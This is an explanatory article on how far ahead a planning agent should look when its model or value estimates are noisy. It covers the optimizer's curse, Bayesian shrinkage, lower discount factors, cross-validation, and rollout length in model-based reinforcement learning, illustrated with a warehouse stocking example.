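*The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on Columbia University's statistics blog, points out that the plan with the highest estimate is still the best bet, even though that estimate is inflated, if the agent has the same prior for every plan and all the estimates are equally noisy. But long plans usually have noisier estimates than short ones. Suppose an agent compares five ten-step plans with five ninety-step plans, all equally good, and the noise variance is proportional to length. The long plans' errors are then three times as large, and the plan with the highest estimate is a long one about 87% of the time. Even if the short plans were slightly better, the agent would usually choose a long one.

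The overestimation that comes from choosing the best-looking option also builds up within a long plan. Suppose that at each simulated step the agent picks the better-looking of two equally good actions, and its estimates have independent errors of standard deviation s. It will overestimate the reward by 0.56s per step on average, or 56s over 100 steps. If it had fixed the actions in advance, the typical error over 100 steps would be 10s.

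To correct this, Smith and Winkler propose the same Bayesian shrinkage as before. The agent knows the estimates but not the true values when it chooses, so it should rank plans by their expected true value given the estimates. If the prior is right, those expected values are correct on average for any set of estimates, so picking the highest introduces no bias.

A comment on *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*, a blog post about the paper, gives an example where this changes the agent's choice. One box has an accurate label and holds 50 gold coins. Nine others hold 45 coins each, but their labels can be wrong by almost 20 coins in either direction, and the highest label is 60. An agent that trusts the labels takes that box and gets 45 coins. An agent whose prior is that such boxes hold 45 coins on average, with a standard deviation of 5, estimates that the box labelled 60 holds about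 49, so it correctly takes the box with 50.

### Why a calibrated agent needs no cut-off

Höltgen's proof, described in the first section, shows that an agent can't gain on average by counting only the first ten days if its probabilities are calibrated for every plan it compares.

A well-known theorem supports the same conclusion about forecasts. Free information never lowers the expected value of a decision, because the agent can always ignore it and choose as it would have anyway. I. J. Good published the best-known proof in 1967, but Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, finds a forerunner in a 1931 paper by Hosiasson.

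Suppose the warehouse can order extra stock for a weekend ten days away. The order earns $30 if the weekend is busy and loses $40 if it is quiet, and both are equally likely. Without a forecast, the agent should order nothing extra. The table shows the average profit with a forecast that is equally reliable for busy and quiet weekends.

| How often the forecast is right | Agent ignores it | Agent takes it at face value | Agent weighs it correctly |
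|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | $0 | −$0.75 | $0 |
| 60% | $0 | $1.00 | $1.00 |
| 90% | $0 | $11.50 | $11.50 |

The agent that weighs the forecast correctly acts on it only if the forecast is right more than about 57% of the time, so this agent never does worse than the others. The agent that takes the forecast at face value loses money when it is right 55% of the time. Cutting that agent's horizon to nine days would be a crude substitute for calibration, because it would prevent the loss but also give up the $1.00 or $11.50 that a better forecast would earn.

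The guarantee applies only to averages. Gabaix and Laibson give the example of a driver who sees a pothole in the distance. Swerving would cause a loss of 2 and hitting this pothole a loss of 4, but the average pothole causes a loss of 1, and potholes are hard to judge from far away. If the driver puts a weight of 0.1 on what they see and 0.9 on the average, they estimate a loss of 1.3 on average, so they typically keep going and hit the pothole. This was the right decision given the information, and the policy works well over many potholes. If a single large loss could bankrupt the warehouse, the designer needs to build that into the rewards, because correct probabilities won't prevent it.

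The argument also leaves out the time and resources needed to compute a forecast. An agent that spends an hour simulating next month keeps customers waiting while it does so.

### When the prior is wrong

One objection is that real agents don't have correct probabilities. Ben-Haim asks where the necessary distributions would come from. In the box example, an agent whose prior had a standard deviation of 7 coins instead of 5 would estimate about 51 for the box labelled 60 and choose wrongly. Mudd, Friedberg and colleagues (2025) face this problem at Meta, where analysts use the same online experiments to pick the best product changes and to measure their effects. They note in *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* that Bayesian corrections may be especially sensitive to the prior when the analyst has already selected the winners.

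However, the weight doesn't have to be exactly right. If an agent gives a forecast the weight w, its average squared error is

(1 − w)²·σ_u² + w²·σ_k²

This error is lowest when w = D(k), and it is lower than the error of the prior mean alone whenever w is between 0 and 2D(k). So an agent does better using a forecast than ignoring it, as long as it gives the forecast less than twice the right weight. The next table applies this rule when the true α is 0.1.

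| α that the agent assumes | Weight it gives at 90 steps | Lead time beyond which it should ignore forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 (correct) | 0.10 | none |
| 0.05 | 0.18 | none |
| 0.02 | 0.36 | 17 steps |
| 0 (takes forecasts at face value) | 1 | 10 steps |

An agent that underestimates its noise variance by half still gains from every forecast, while one that underestimates it fivefold needs a cut-off at about 17 steps. The right horizon therefore depends on both how overconfident the agent is and how noisy its model is. Cut-offs may need to be shorter than those in the table, because a planner selects the plans it overestimates most. Agents are also more likely to be overconfident than underconfident. *The best cause will disappoint you* (2026), an introduction to the curse for people choosing between charities, quotes a warning that people who adjust rough estimates downwards usually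 don't adjust them nearly enough.

An agent unsure of its prior could keep a range of probabilities instead of a single number. But *Can free evidence be bad?* shows that the theorem about free information doesn't carry over to such agents under the plausible decision rules they could use, so looking further ahead isn't always safe for them, even in principle.

Ben-Haim describes another option that needs no prior. The agent sets a minimum acceptable result and picks the plan that would still achieve it under the largest errors. A plan's robustness is its estimated value minus the minimum, divided by the typical size of its error. Suppose a short plan should earn $100, give or take $5, and a long plan $130, give or take $30. If the minimum is $90, the short plan's robustness is 2 and the long plan's is 1.3, so the agent picks the short plan. If the minimum is $98, the short plan's robustness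 falls to 0.4 and the long plan's to 1.1, so the agent picks the long plan. The method doesn't always favour short plans, and the designer still has to know how large the errors are.

### Planning until the uncertainty is resolved

Even with a correct prior, an agent can rarely do the Bayesian calculation exactly. Today's forecast for day 60 is vague, but by then the agent will have seen 59 more days of sales. A fully Bayesian plan accounts for this by specifying what to do in every state of knowledge the agent might reach, and there are usually far too many to consider.

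Arumugam and Singh (2022), in *Planning to the Information Horizon of BAMDPs via Epistemic State Abstraction*, look for a point at which an agent can stop reasoning about what it might learn. The agent knows that its environment is one of a finite list, but not which one. They define the information horizon as the number of steps after which the agent is certain to know which environment it is in, whatever policy it follows and whatever happens. The agent first works out the best achievable reward in each environment on the list. Then it plans over its possible beliefs only up to the information horizon, and uses those known values for everything after it. This truncates the planning over beliefs without losing anything, because rewards beyond the information horizon still count in full.

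Suppose the warehouse plans a year ahead, with 100 possible stock levels and 100 possible states of belief about demand, and will know the demand pattern after seven days. By Arumugam and Singh's formula, planning over beliefs for only those seven days takes about 1/35 as much computation as planning over them for all 365.

In practice, the information horizon may be infinite. This happens if even one policy could leave the agent unsure, such as never stocking a new snack and so never learning how well it sells. Daily sales are also random, so they rarely make an agent completely certain of anything. The designer also has to supply the information horizon in advance, and Arumugam and Singh acknowledge that designers will seldom know it.

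An agent that is never completely certain can round its beliefs to a limited set of values, so that nearly certain counts as certain. If rounding changes the probabilities by at most δ and each step's reward is between 0 and 1, the resulting policy loses at most 4δ(H − 1)H² over H steps. To guarantee a loss of no more than 10% of the largest possible total reward, δ has to be below about 0.0003 for ten steps and 0.0000025 for a hundred. In the worst case, then, a plan ten times as long may need beliefs about a hundred times as precise. An agent that can only approximate its beliefs therefore has a reason to plan over a shorter period, even when its prior is right.

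### Events that the model leaves out

An agent can't give the right weight to a possibility it has never considered. Gabaix and Laibson quote the economist Eugen von Böhm-Bawerk, who wrote in 1890 of future "wants that never come to mind at all". Arumugam and Singh's method assumes that the agent's list of possible environments includes the true one. If a competitor opens across the street and no environment on the list includes one, the agent may become certain of something false.

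The agent can assign some probability to model failures it can't describe. If the chance of failure is the same at every step and all plans do equally well after a failure, this has the same effect as a discount factor. But plans often differ in how well they do after a failure. For example, a warehouse with cash in the bank will cope better with a new competitor than one holding six months' supply of a snack that customers no longer buy from it.

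Shortening the horizon can make this problem worse unless the agent's value estimate includes the value of cash and other flexible resources left at the end of the plan.

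## Lowering the discount factor when the model is poor

A designer who can't estimate a separate weight for each lead time can still lower the discount factor that the agent plans with. This is a cruder correction, but it can improve the agent's choices.

### Two discount factors

Jiang and colleagues study an agent that estimates a model from data and then follows the policy that is best in that model, as if the model were exact. The agent plans with a discount factor γ between 0 and γ_eval, the discount factor used to judge its policy. The planning loss is the largest gap, over all states, between the value of the best policy and the value of the agent's policy. Both values are calculated in the real environment with γ_eval, so the agent gets no credit for a policy that does well only in the short term.

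When an agent plans with an estimated model, lowering the discount factor γ reduces the influence of the model's errors on which policy the agent picks, but it also makes the agent optimise something other than what the designer cares about.

### Fewer policies to choose from

Jiang and colleagues explain the benefit of a lower discount factor by counting the policies that could be optimal. Suppose we know the rewards but not how actions change the state. With γ = 0, the only policy that could be optimal takes the action with the highest immediate reward in every state. With γ close to 1, almost any policy could be optimal, because later consequences can outweigh any immediate reward. To prove this, Jiang and colleagues take a policy and construct a world where it is optimal. Following the policy leads to the best state and keeps the agent there, while any other action leads permanently to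 a worse state. The construction restricts the policy in only two states, so with ten states and two actions, at least 2^8 = 256 of the 1,024 possible policies could be optimal.

Raising γ can add policies to the set of those that are optimal in some possible world, but it never removes any. Suppose a policy is optimal in one world for γ = 0.5. In a slower version of that world, each step leaves the state unchanged with probability 8/9 and otherwise moves it as before. An agent with γ = 0.9 ranks all policies in the slower world exactly as an agent with γ = 0.5 ranks them in the original, so the same policy is optimal for γ = 0.9 in the slower world.

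The optimizer's curse gets worse as the agent compares more policies. Statisticians face the same problem, which they call overfitting, when they fit a very flexible curve to a few data points.

### The bound and the horizon it suggests

Suppose the agent has seen n outcomes of every action in every state, and rewards lie between 0 and 1. With probability at least 1 − δ, the planning loss is then at most

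(γ_eval − γ)/((1 − γ_eval)(1 − γ)) + (2/(1 − γ)²)·√(log(2|S||A||Π|/δ)/2n)

Here |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions, and |Π| is the number of policies that could be optimal at γ. The first term is the loss from planning with the wrong discount factor, which falls to zero as γ rises to γ_eval. The second is the loss from planning with the wrong model, which grows with γ. Like the value-error bound for random worlds, the second term contains the factor 1/(1−γ) twice.

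The bound is easier to read in terms of effective horizons. Write H for 1/(1−γ_eval), h for 1/(1−γ) and ε for the square root. The bound becomes

H − h + 2εh²

If we hold |Π| fixed, we can easily solve for the best horizon, though Jiang and colleagues don't do so. Adding a step to h lowers the first part by 1 and raises the second by about 4εh. These changes balance at h = 1/(4ε), so the best horizon is 1/(4ε) or H, whichever is shorter. Here ε is an upper bound on the error in a one-step prediction of value, as a share of the largest possible value. A bound of 1% therefore suggests planning about 25 steps ahead. Since ε shrinks with the square root of n, the agent needs four times as much data to plan twice as far ahead.

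The table applies the rule to a problem with ten states, two actions, γ_eval = 0.99 and δ = 0.05, with |Π| held at its maximum of 1,024. The table's values are calculated from the bound and do not appear in the original paper.

| Samples of each action in each state | Best effective horizon | Matching γ | Bound on loss at the best horizon | Bound on loss at 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 | 0.90 | 95 | 522 |
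| 100,000 | 30 | 0.97 | 85 | 165 |
| 1,000,000 | 96 | 0.99 | 52 | 52 |

No policy can lose more than 100 in this problem, so a guarantee of losing at most 95 is almost useless. Even that guarantee requires 200,000 observations, though the problem has only ten states. The bound therefore shows which way the horizon should move as data accumulate, but it is a poor guide to how long the horizon should be.

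The number of policies also has little effect on the bound. Increasing it from one to 1,024 raises ε by about 43%, while increasing the horizon from 1 step to 100 raises h² by a factor of 10,000. Although the proof is about choosing among too many policies, the formula favours short horizons mainly because errors accumulate and more reward is at stake over longer ones.

The policy-counting argument assumes the rewards are known. Jiang and colleagues prove a second bound without that assumption, replacing the number of policies with a measure of how well the policies' values could fit random noise. They didn't prove that this measure grows with γ, but it clearly did in 10,000 random problems.

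### Tests on small problems

To test whether real losses follow the same pattern as the bound, Jiang and colleagues generated 1,000 random problems with ten states, two actions and γ_eval = 0.99. Each action could lead to any of five randomly chosen states. For each problem, they created 1,000 datasets of each size (5, 10, 20 or 50 sequences of ten random actions). They then planned with values of γ from 0 to 0.99 and measured the loss.

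In a typical problem, the loss fell as γ rose from zero, reached a minimum and then rose again. The average best γ increased with the amount of data but stayed between 0.4 and 0.65, an effective horizon of only two or three steps in problems judged over about a hundred steps. The best γ also tended to increase with more data in almost every individual problem.

As γ rose, the policy's value in the estimated model kept improving even where its value in the real environment was getting worse, so the agent could not have detected the problem from its own model.

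These datasets averaged 2.5 to 25 samples of each action in each state. With so few samples, the rule above would give γ = 0, so it is too pessimistic even about the short horizons that worked best.

Short horizons probably suit random problems of this kind. Each action can send the agent to any of half the states, so after a few steps it hardly matters where the agent started. *On Structural Properties of MDPs that Bound Loss Due to Shallow Planning* (Jiang, Singh and Tewari, 2016) looks for features of a problem that limit the loss from a short horizon when the model is accurate. Two of them are how much states differ in value and how much an action can change what happens next. If the agent plans with γ = 0.9 instead of 0.99, and state values at γ = 0.9 differ by at most 1, one of the paper's bounds limits the loss to 9, while the first term of the general bound allows 90. A short horizon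 does more harm in a warehouse with a ten-day delivery time, because once stock runs out the warehouse stays empty for ten days, and only an earlier order could have prevented that.

Jiang and colleagues also tested tree search, where the model can be exact but the agent can't examine every future. They used RockSample, a standard test problem in which a robot searches a grid for valuable rocks. Before each move, the search program simulated 5,000, 20,000 or 100,000 futures, with a maximum depth between 0 and 20 steps. An intermediate depth always gave the highest reward, and the best depth increased with the number of simulations. A small sample of futures is a poor model, so the same trade-off appears even when the simulator makes no mistakes.

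Jiang and colleagues suggest choosing γ by cross-validation. The designer splits the recorded transitions at random into three parts. For each candidate γ, the agent plans with a model estimated from two parts, and the designer scores the resulting policy with γ_eval in a model estimated from the third. The designer repeats this until each part has been used once for testing, then picks the γ with the best average score. Across 10,000 random problems, no fixed γ did well at every dataset size, but cross-validation came close to the best fixed value at each size.

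The method has a weakness when data are scarce. If the test model's data include an action only twice, and both times it led to the same state, the model gives that result a probability of 1. Such a model can make a short-sighted policy look better than it is, because the model leaves out much of the real world's randomness.

### The discount factor as a failure rate

Another argument bases the discount factor on the model's failure rate, which the designer can try to estimate. Suppose the model fails with probability p at each step, and the agent gains nothing more after a failure. The agent then receives a reward k steps away only if the model doesn't fail in those k steps, which has probability (1 − p)^k. The reward's expected weight is γ^k·(1 − p)^k, or [γ(1 − p)]^k, so the agent should plan as if its discount factor were γ(1 − p).

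| Chance of failure per step | Discount factor, starting from 0.99 | Effective horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.99 | 100 steps |
| 0.1% | 0.989 | 91 steps |
| 1% | 0.980 | 50 steps |
| 5% | 0.941 | 17 steps |
| 20% | 0.792 | 5 steps |

The right p is the chance of an error bad enough to make the rest of the plan worthless, which is usually much lower than the chance of any error.

An agent that guards against the worst case should use the same discount factor, as Hu, Yang and colleagues (2022) prove in *On the Role of Discount Factor in Offline Reinforcement Learning*. Suppose that at each step, with probability p, an adversary can move the agent to any state. The adversary will pick the state with the lowest value, v. The value of an action is then

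reward + γ(1 − p)·(expected value of the next state) + γpv

The last term is the same for every action, so it can't affect which one is best. Dropping it leaves ordinary planning with a discount factor of γ(1 − p).

Hu and colleagues study offline reinforcement learning, in which the agent learns only from recorded data. They prove a performance guarantee for an agent whose only safeguard is a lower discount factor, provided p shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√N, where N is the number of recorded transitions. When p is much larger than 1 − γ, the effective horizon is about 1/p, so it grows roughly in proportion to √N. The 1/(4ε) rule gives the same growth rate from a different argument.

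According to Hu and colleagues, a lower discount factor helps when the data are few or cover good behaviour poorly, even if the agent already has other protection against model errors. They say it also helps when data are plentiful but the agent has no other protection. Their tests on small problems and on a standard collection of simulated robot data supported both claims.

The proof also shows that a lower discount factor does not steer the agent away from actions it has never tried, because the worst-case term is the same for every action. If the warehouse has never ordered more than 100 units, its model may make absurd predictions for an order of 500. A lower γ reduces the weight of that order's later effects, but an absurd profit on the first day still counts in full.

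### When the value estimate is the weak point

A lower discount factor can also help an agent that has an exact model but a poor value estimate. Petrik and Scherrer (2008), in *Biasing Approximate Dynamic Programming with a Lower Discount Factor*, found an example in the video game Tetris. The rules of Tetris are known, but there are too many board positions to store a value for each, so their program estimated values from a few features of the board. The natural discount factor, γ, is 1, because a line removed later counts as much as one removed now. The program removed about 4,000 lines per game with γ = 1 and just over 20,000 with γ between 0.84 and 0.88, an effective horizon of six to eight moves.

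Petrik and Scherrer first tried to explain this improvement with an error bound similar in form to the one above, in which the approximation error grows with the cube of the effective horizon. For γ_eval = 0.9, an error of 0.2% of the largest possible value would be enough to favor a lower discount factor. But they showed that such bounds can exaggerate the true error by a factor of up to 1,000 when γ = 0.999, so the bound can't fully explain the improvement.

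Their second explanation is that rewards in Tetris are sparse. A line takes ten squares and each piece fills four, so the player removes a line about every 2.5 moves, while the value estimate can be wrong on every move. Lowering γ therefore reduces the accumulated error by more than it reduces the reward the agent takes into account. This should help only if rewards are still frequent compared with the shorter horizon. If a game gave a reward only every fifty moves, a program with γ = 0.86 would give the next one a weight of about 0.0005, too little to have much effect on its choices.

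Amit, Meir and Ciosek (2020), in *Discount Factor as a Regularizer in Reinforcement Learning*, show exactly what a lower discount factor does to a learned value estimate. They analyse temporal-difference learning, a common method that repeatedly adjusts the estimate for one state towards the reward just received plus the discounted estimate for the next state. Running it with a lower γ gives the same sequence of estimates as running it with γ_eval, slightly larger rewards, a smaller learning rate and a penalty of

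((γ_eval − γ)/2γ)·(value estimate)²

The penalty pulls large estimates towards zero, which limits the damage from a few lucky observations. But the method applies the penalty each time it uses a recorded visit to a state, so estimates for rarely visited states get little correction and those for unvisited states get none. A designer would want to correct these estimates the most, since they have the least data behind them.

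In experiments on small grids, Amit and colleagues found that lowering γ helped most when there was little data and the data covered the states evenly. It also helped more when the agent moved slowly between parts of the grid, so that a short record showed only some of it. On simulated robots with 200,000 steps of experience, a γ of about 0.99 worked best. With less experience, lower values usually did better, though results varied a lot between robots. Keeping γ high and adding a standard penalty on the size of the value estimate's parameters worked about as well as lowering γ on the grids, but was sometimes better and sometimes worse on the robots.

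Designers can get some of the benefit of a lower discount factor without lowering it. In *Mitigating Planner Overfitting in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Arumugam, Abel and colleagues (2018) compare three ways to stop a planner from exploiting its model's mistakes. They repeated the discounting experiment on random problems and found the same U-shape. They then kept γ at 0.99 and had the agent plan as if it would sometimes act at random. The results nearly mirrored those for discounting, with a moderate amount of randomness working best and less needed as data increased. Arumugam and colleagues suggest that the randomness may in effect shorten the planning horizon, because random actions make distant states harder to predict.

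Their third method limits the complexity of the policy. They used a learned model to train neural network policies of different sizes to land a simulated spacecraft. Performance in the model kept improving as the networks got larger, but performance in the actual simulator got worse beyond about 250 units. Here the designer can reduce overfitting by choosing a smaller network, without changing the horizon.

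Low discount factors can also cause a technical problem for neural networks. With γ = 0.5, a reward one step away has a weight of a half, and one twenty steps away about a millionth. The difference in value between a good and a bad action may therefore be large in one state and tiny in another. *Using a Logarithmic Mapping to Enable Lower Discount Factors in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) presents experiments suggesting that low discount factors perform badly mainly because these differences vary so much between states, not simply because they are small. Learning values on a logarithmic scale made the differences more even and allowed lower discount factors. So if an agent does badly with a low γ, the cause may be its learning method rather than its short horizon.

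### Raising the discount factor as the agent learns

Since the best γ rises with the amount of data, an agent that keeps learning should gradually lengthen its horizon. *POMRL* (Khetarpal, Vernade and colleagues, 2022) studies this for an agent that faces a series of related tasks and gets little data on each. The agent combines the average of what it saw in earlier tasks with the new data. A retailer opening a new shop could do the same, starting from the demand patterns of its existing shops.

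In one experiment, an agent worked through 15 similar random tasks, with only five samples of each action in each state per task. Its plans were evaluated with a discount factor of γ_eval = 0.99. The best discount factor for planning, γ, was below 0.5 in the first tasks and above 0.7 by the end, even though the amount of data per task stayed the same. When the tasks had little in common, the best γ stayed around 0.5 however many the agent had seen. Experience from other tasks therefore justifies planning further ahead only to the extent that it improves the agent's model of the current task.

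Khetarpal and colleagues also derive a formula for γ from their bound, γ = (1 − C)/(1 + C), where C measures the model's error. It has almost the same form as the one above. Setting C = 2ε gives an effective horizon of 1/(4ε) + 1/2, which differs from the earlier rule by half a step. Their proposition switches to γ = 1 when C is below 1/2, but the formula minimizes the bound for every C between 0 and 1.

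They tested a schedule based on this bound and another, adapted from earlier work, in which the effective horizon grows with the fifth root of the amount of data. Under the fifth-root schedule, the agent needs 32 times as much data to plan twice as far ahead, compared with four times under the square-root rule. Both schedules did far better than a fixed γ of 0.99 and about as well as the best fixed value chosen in hindsight. The comparison is biased in favor of the first schedule, because the researchers added an offset of 0.25 to 0.5 to it after seeing which values of γ worked. They also tested too few tasks to determine which growth rate is right.

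### When the agent can't see the whole state

Besides limited data, gaps in what the agent can observe can also be a reason to shorten the horizon. A warehouse program may have exact data on its stock but none on what a competitor plans to charge next week. Lefebvre and Durand (2024), in *On Shallow Planning Under Partial Observability*, study how such gaps affect the best discount factor.

Lefebvre and Durand use the fact that, in any problem with finitely many states and actions, there is a discount factor above which the best policy no longer changes. Planning with a discount factor above this threshold gains nothing and gives model errors more influence. They generated 10,000 random problems with ten states, then merged states so that the agent could distinguish only eight, six, four, two or one. The threshold tended to fall as the agent could distinguish fewer states. With only one observation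 it was zero, because the agent has to act the same way everywhere and can't respond to the states its actions lead to.

In another experiment, agents had to balance a pole on a moving cart with different amounts of sensor noise. Without noise, the highest discount factor tested, 0.98, gave the best results. With moderate noise, lower discount factors could do better, and with heavy noise no agent learned the task.

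In the merged problems, the agent reacted only to its latest observation. An agent that remembers earlier observations can often work out what a single one doesn't show, such as which way the pole is moving. Designers should therefore consider giving the agent a memory before shortening its horizon.

### What a single discount factor can't do

A lower discount factor also reduces the weight of distant results that are easy to predict. Suppose a supplier offers the warehouse a contract that costs $1,000 today and guarantees savings of $20 a day for 100 days, starting today, whatever happens to demand. With γ = 0.99, the savings are worth about $1,268, so the agent should sign. If the designer lowers γ to about 0.94 to allow for a 5% daily chance that the demand model fails, the savings are worth only about $335, and the agent wrongly refuses.

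The designer could use 0.94 for profits that depend on demand and 0.99 for the contract, but would have to know in advance which rewards the model predicts well. Another option is to vary the horizon by state. *Learning to Combat Compounding-Error* (2019) describes an agent that learns how much model error builds up around each state and plans further ahead where that error is smaller. In experiments, the agent learned good policies more efficiently than the model-based and model-free methods it was compared with.

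A short horizon can also do harm in only a few states. Lefebvre and Durand point out that a few states can be the only reason a problem needs a high discount factor. For the warehouse, these might be the days in September when it has to order stock that will sell in December. An agent with γ = 0.94 gives a sale 90 days away a weight of about 0.4%, so it will get that order wrong even if it handles the rest of the year well.

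## Limiting the number of simulated steps in training

A designer can keep the discount factor high and limit how many steps the agent simulates. The agent then uses a value estimate for everything after the last simulated step, so a supplier's contract that pays off over 100 days still counts at nearly full weight. This works only if the value estimate is good, and many agents have to learn it from the same short simulations.

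### Short rollouts from real states

The common advice to keep rollouts short comes largely from *When to Trust Your Model* (Janner, Fu and colleagues, 2019), which introduced model-based policy optimization (MBPO). Many earlier methods simulated each episode from its beginning, so a 1,000-step task needed a 1,000-step rollout. MBPO starts its rollouts from states the agent has really visited. Each rollout can then be very short, because together they cover the whole task. The agent learns as follows:

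1. It trains seven neural networks on all its real experience. Each network predicts a probability distribution for the next state and reward.
2. It takes one step in the real environment and records what happens.
3. It draws 400 states at random from its records and simulates k steps from each with its current policy. For each prediction it picks one of the seven networks at random.
4. It updates its policy and value estimate 20 to 40 times on the simulated steps, using soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard method for learning from recorded transitions.

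The agent repeats the last three steps 1,000 times before it retrains the networks. A warehouse program that learned this way would run 400 simulations for every real day, each starting from a random past morning and covering a few days under its current ordering policy.

Janner and colleagues tested MBPO on simulated robots. On Ant, a four-legged robot, MBPO did as well after 300,000 real steps as SAC without a model did after 3 million. MBPO also makes more updates per real step, but that alone can't explain the difference, because SAC with equally many updates and no simulated data learned only slightly faster than usual.

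The rollouts were very short. On three of the six tasks, k stayed at 1. On Hopper, a one-legged robot, k rose from 1 to 15 as the agent gathered data, and on Ant and a humanoid robot it rose from 1 to 25. In further tests on Hopper, keeping k at 1 preserved much of the benefit. The model was fairly accurate over 200 steps, but the agent learned less well from 200-step rollouts than from shorter ones, and it couldn't learn effectively from 500-step rollouts.

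### Model error and stale data

A one-step rollout accumulates less model error than a 15-step one, but it stays closer to its starting state. Earlier versions of the policy reached those starting states, and the current policy might never go there. A longer rollout gives the simulated agent more time to move towards the states the current policy would visit.

Janner and colleagues derive a bound that includes both effects. Let ε_m be the model's error in next-step probabilities under the current policy, and let ε_π be the largest difference in action probabilities between the current policy and the one that collected the data. If no reward exceeds M, the policy's real value falls short of the value estimated from the rollouts by at most

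2M·[γ^k·ε_π/(1−γ)² + k·ε_m/(1−γ)]

The first term here, which combines two terms from the paper, measures staleness and shrinks as k grows. The second term measures model error and grows with k. Going from k to k + 1 steps lowers the bound as long as γ^k·ε_π is larger than ε_m. With γ = 0.99, ε_π = 0.1 and ε_m = 0.05, the best k is about 70. If ε_m is larger than ε_π, the best k is zero.

The first version of the bound gave no reason to use a model. An agent can easily measure its model's error on old data, but not under a new policy, so Janner and colleagues initially assumed a worst case of ε_m + 2ε_π. That is always larger than ε_π, so the best k was always zero. They then measured how fast the error grew as the policy moved away from the one that collected the data, and found that it grew more slowly when the model was trained on more data. When the measured error replaces the worst case,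 the bound can favour a positive k. The argument for short rollouts therefore depends on experiments as well as mathematics. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* compares the method to using an economic model that is valid only near conditions already observed.

### Why short rollouts were not enough

Later tests showed that MBPO can fail even with the shortest possible rollouts. Barkley and Fridovich-Keil (2024), in *Stealing That Free Lunch*, ran it with k = 1. It learned faster than SAC on six tasks from OpenAI Gym, a standard collection of test environments. But it usually did worse than SAC on 15 tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite, which has similar robots and the same physics engine. On six of these, it never improved on a random policy.

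The rollouts on the six failed tasks can't have been too long, because a one-step rollout has no compounding error. The model's one-step predictions on these tasks were typically off by more than 25% of the size of the correct answer, and on the hopping tasks by more than 100%. This inaccuracy was only part of the problem. When the researchers replaced the model with the exact simulator, the agent started to learn on tasks where it had failed, but on four of the six tasks in this test it still didn't consistently learn faster than SAC.

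In *A Forensic Analysis of Synthetic Data in RL* (Barkley and Fridovich-Keil, 2025), the same researchers found two causes of MBPO's failures. First, the model learned to predict states and rewards together, and because the two were on different scales, training largely neglected the rewards. The model then predicted rewards near zero, so the agent had little to learn from. Second, the model predicted the change in the state instead of the next state, which made its predictions much more uncertain on these tasks. After the researchers fixed both problems, MBPO beat SAC on five of seven tasks where it had previously failed. A designer whose agent learns badly from simulated data should therefore check the one-step predictions, including the rewards, before shortening the rollouts.

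Newer methods tune rollout length for each task. *WIMLE* (2026) uses between 1 and 8 steps, starting with short rollouts on easy tasks and long ones on hard tasks. On a humanoid hurdling task, its learning remained stable with rollouts of up to 40 steps. The limit of 8 was mainly to save computation, since longer rollouts brought little further benefit. *Double Horizon Model-Based Policy Optimization* (2025) uses one rollout length to reach states that the current policy would visit and another to estimate how good that policy's actions are.

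### How deep to simulate before using a value estimate

Staleness aside, the best depth depends on how accurate the model is compared with the value estimate. An agent that simulates H steps estimates the value of its starting state as

r_0 + γ·r_1 + … + γ^(H−1)·r_(H−1) + γ^H·V(s_H)

where the r's are simulated rewards and V(s_H) is the value estimate for the last simulated state. Park, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Offline Model-Based RL with Action Chunks*, describe the dilemma this creates. A larger H reduces the influence of mistakes in V, because the agent multiplies V by γ^H, but it also gives the model's errors more time to accumulate.

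Suppose that every simulated step adds a to the error and that the value estimate is off by b. If all the errors are in the same direction, the total is

aH + bγ^H

This has the same form as MBPO's bound. Simulating one more step adds a and removes b(1−γ)γ^H. With γ = 0.99 and b = 10, the first step removes 0.1, so if a is more than 0.1, the agent should rely on its value estimate without simulating any steps.

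| Error added per step (a) | Best depth | Total error at best depth | Total error at 10 steps | Total error at 230 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | about 230 steps | 3.3 | 9.1 | 3.3 |
| 0.05 | about 70 steps | 8.4 | 9.5 | 12.5 |
| 0.2 | 0 steps | 10.0 | 11.0 | 47.0 |

The total error here is at most b if the rollout is too short, since the agent still has its value estimate, but it can be much larger if the rollout is too long. A short rollout is therefore safer when the designer doesn't know how accurate the model is, provided the error of the value estimate is limited.

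The formula is crude because it doesn't discount errors in distant rewards, although the agent discounts the rewards. If we discount the errors too, another step is worthwhile whenever the error in that step's predicted reward is less than (1−γ)·b. Suppose the warehouse's value estimate is off by b = $1,000 and γ = 0.99. The agent should then keep simulating as long as its prediction of a day's profit is off by less than $10. If that error starts at zero and grows by $1 a day, the best depth is 10 days, and if it grows by 20 cents a day, 50 days. An intermediate depth is best here only because the error grows along the rollout. If it didn't grow, the agent should simulate either nothing or the whole future.

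Both calculations assume that the value estimate is equally wrong wherever the rollout ends. But an agent that learns its value estimate from rollouts may never learn anything about the states where they end.

### When an exact model makes the agent worse

In *The Edge-of-Reach Problem in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Sims, Lu and colleagues show how badly limiting the number of simulated steps can go wrong. They study offline reinforcement learning, in which agents can't collect new experience. The agents use much the same procedure as MBPO, with rollouts of a few steps from recorded states. Most such methods also subtract a penalty for uncertainty from the simulated rewards, because their designers assumed that model error was the main danger.

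If that were right, a better model should help. Sims and colleagues replaced the learned model with the exact simulator and changed nothing else. An exact model has no uncertainty, so the penalty was zero and all the methods that relied on it became identical. The table shows average scores over three datasets for each robot, where 100 is roughly expert performance. MOBILE was one of the strongest earlier methods, and RAVL is the paper's own method.

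| Robot | MOBILE, learned model | MOBILE, exact model | RAVL, learned model | RAVL, exact model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 85 | 76 | 85 | 88 |
| Hopper | 108 | 32 | 101 | 103 |
| Walker2d | 98 | 8 | 95 | 97 |

The failure comes from temporal-difference learning, which uses the value estimate for each next state to correct the estimate for the state before it. This is harmless in the middle of a rollout, because the next state becomes the starting point of the following step and gets its own correction. But the agent may be able to reach some states only on the last step of a rollout, whatever policy it follows. Sims and colleagues call these edge-of-reach states. The agent repeatedly uses their value estimates to correct those of earlier states, but never corrects the edge-of-reach estimates themselves.

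Suppose the warehouse's records never show more than 100 units in stock, and stock can rise by at most 50 units a day. In a five-day rollout, the agent can have more than 300 units only on the last evening. It never simulates a day that starts with more than 300 units, so it never learns what storing them costs. If its value estimate for 350 units is too high, the agent will learn to order as much as it can. The error also spreads backwards, because the agent uses the inflated value to judge the day before, then the day before that.

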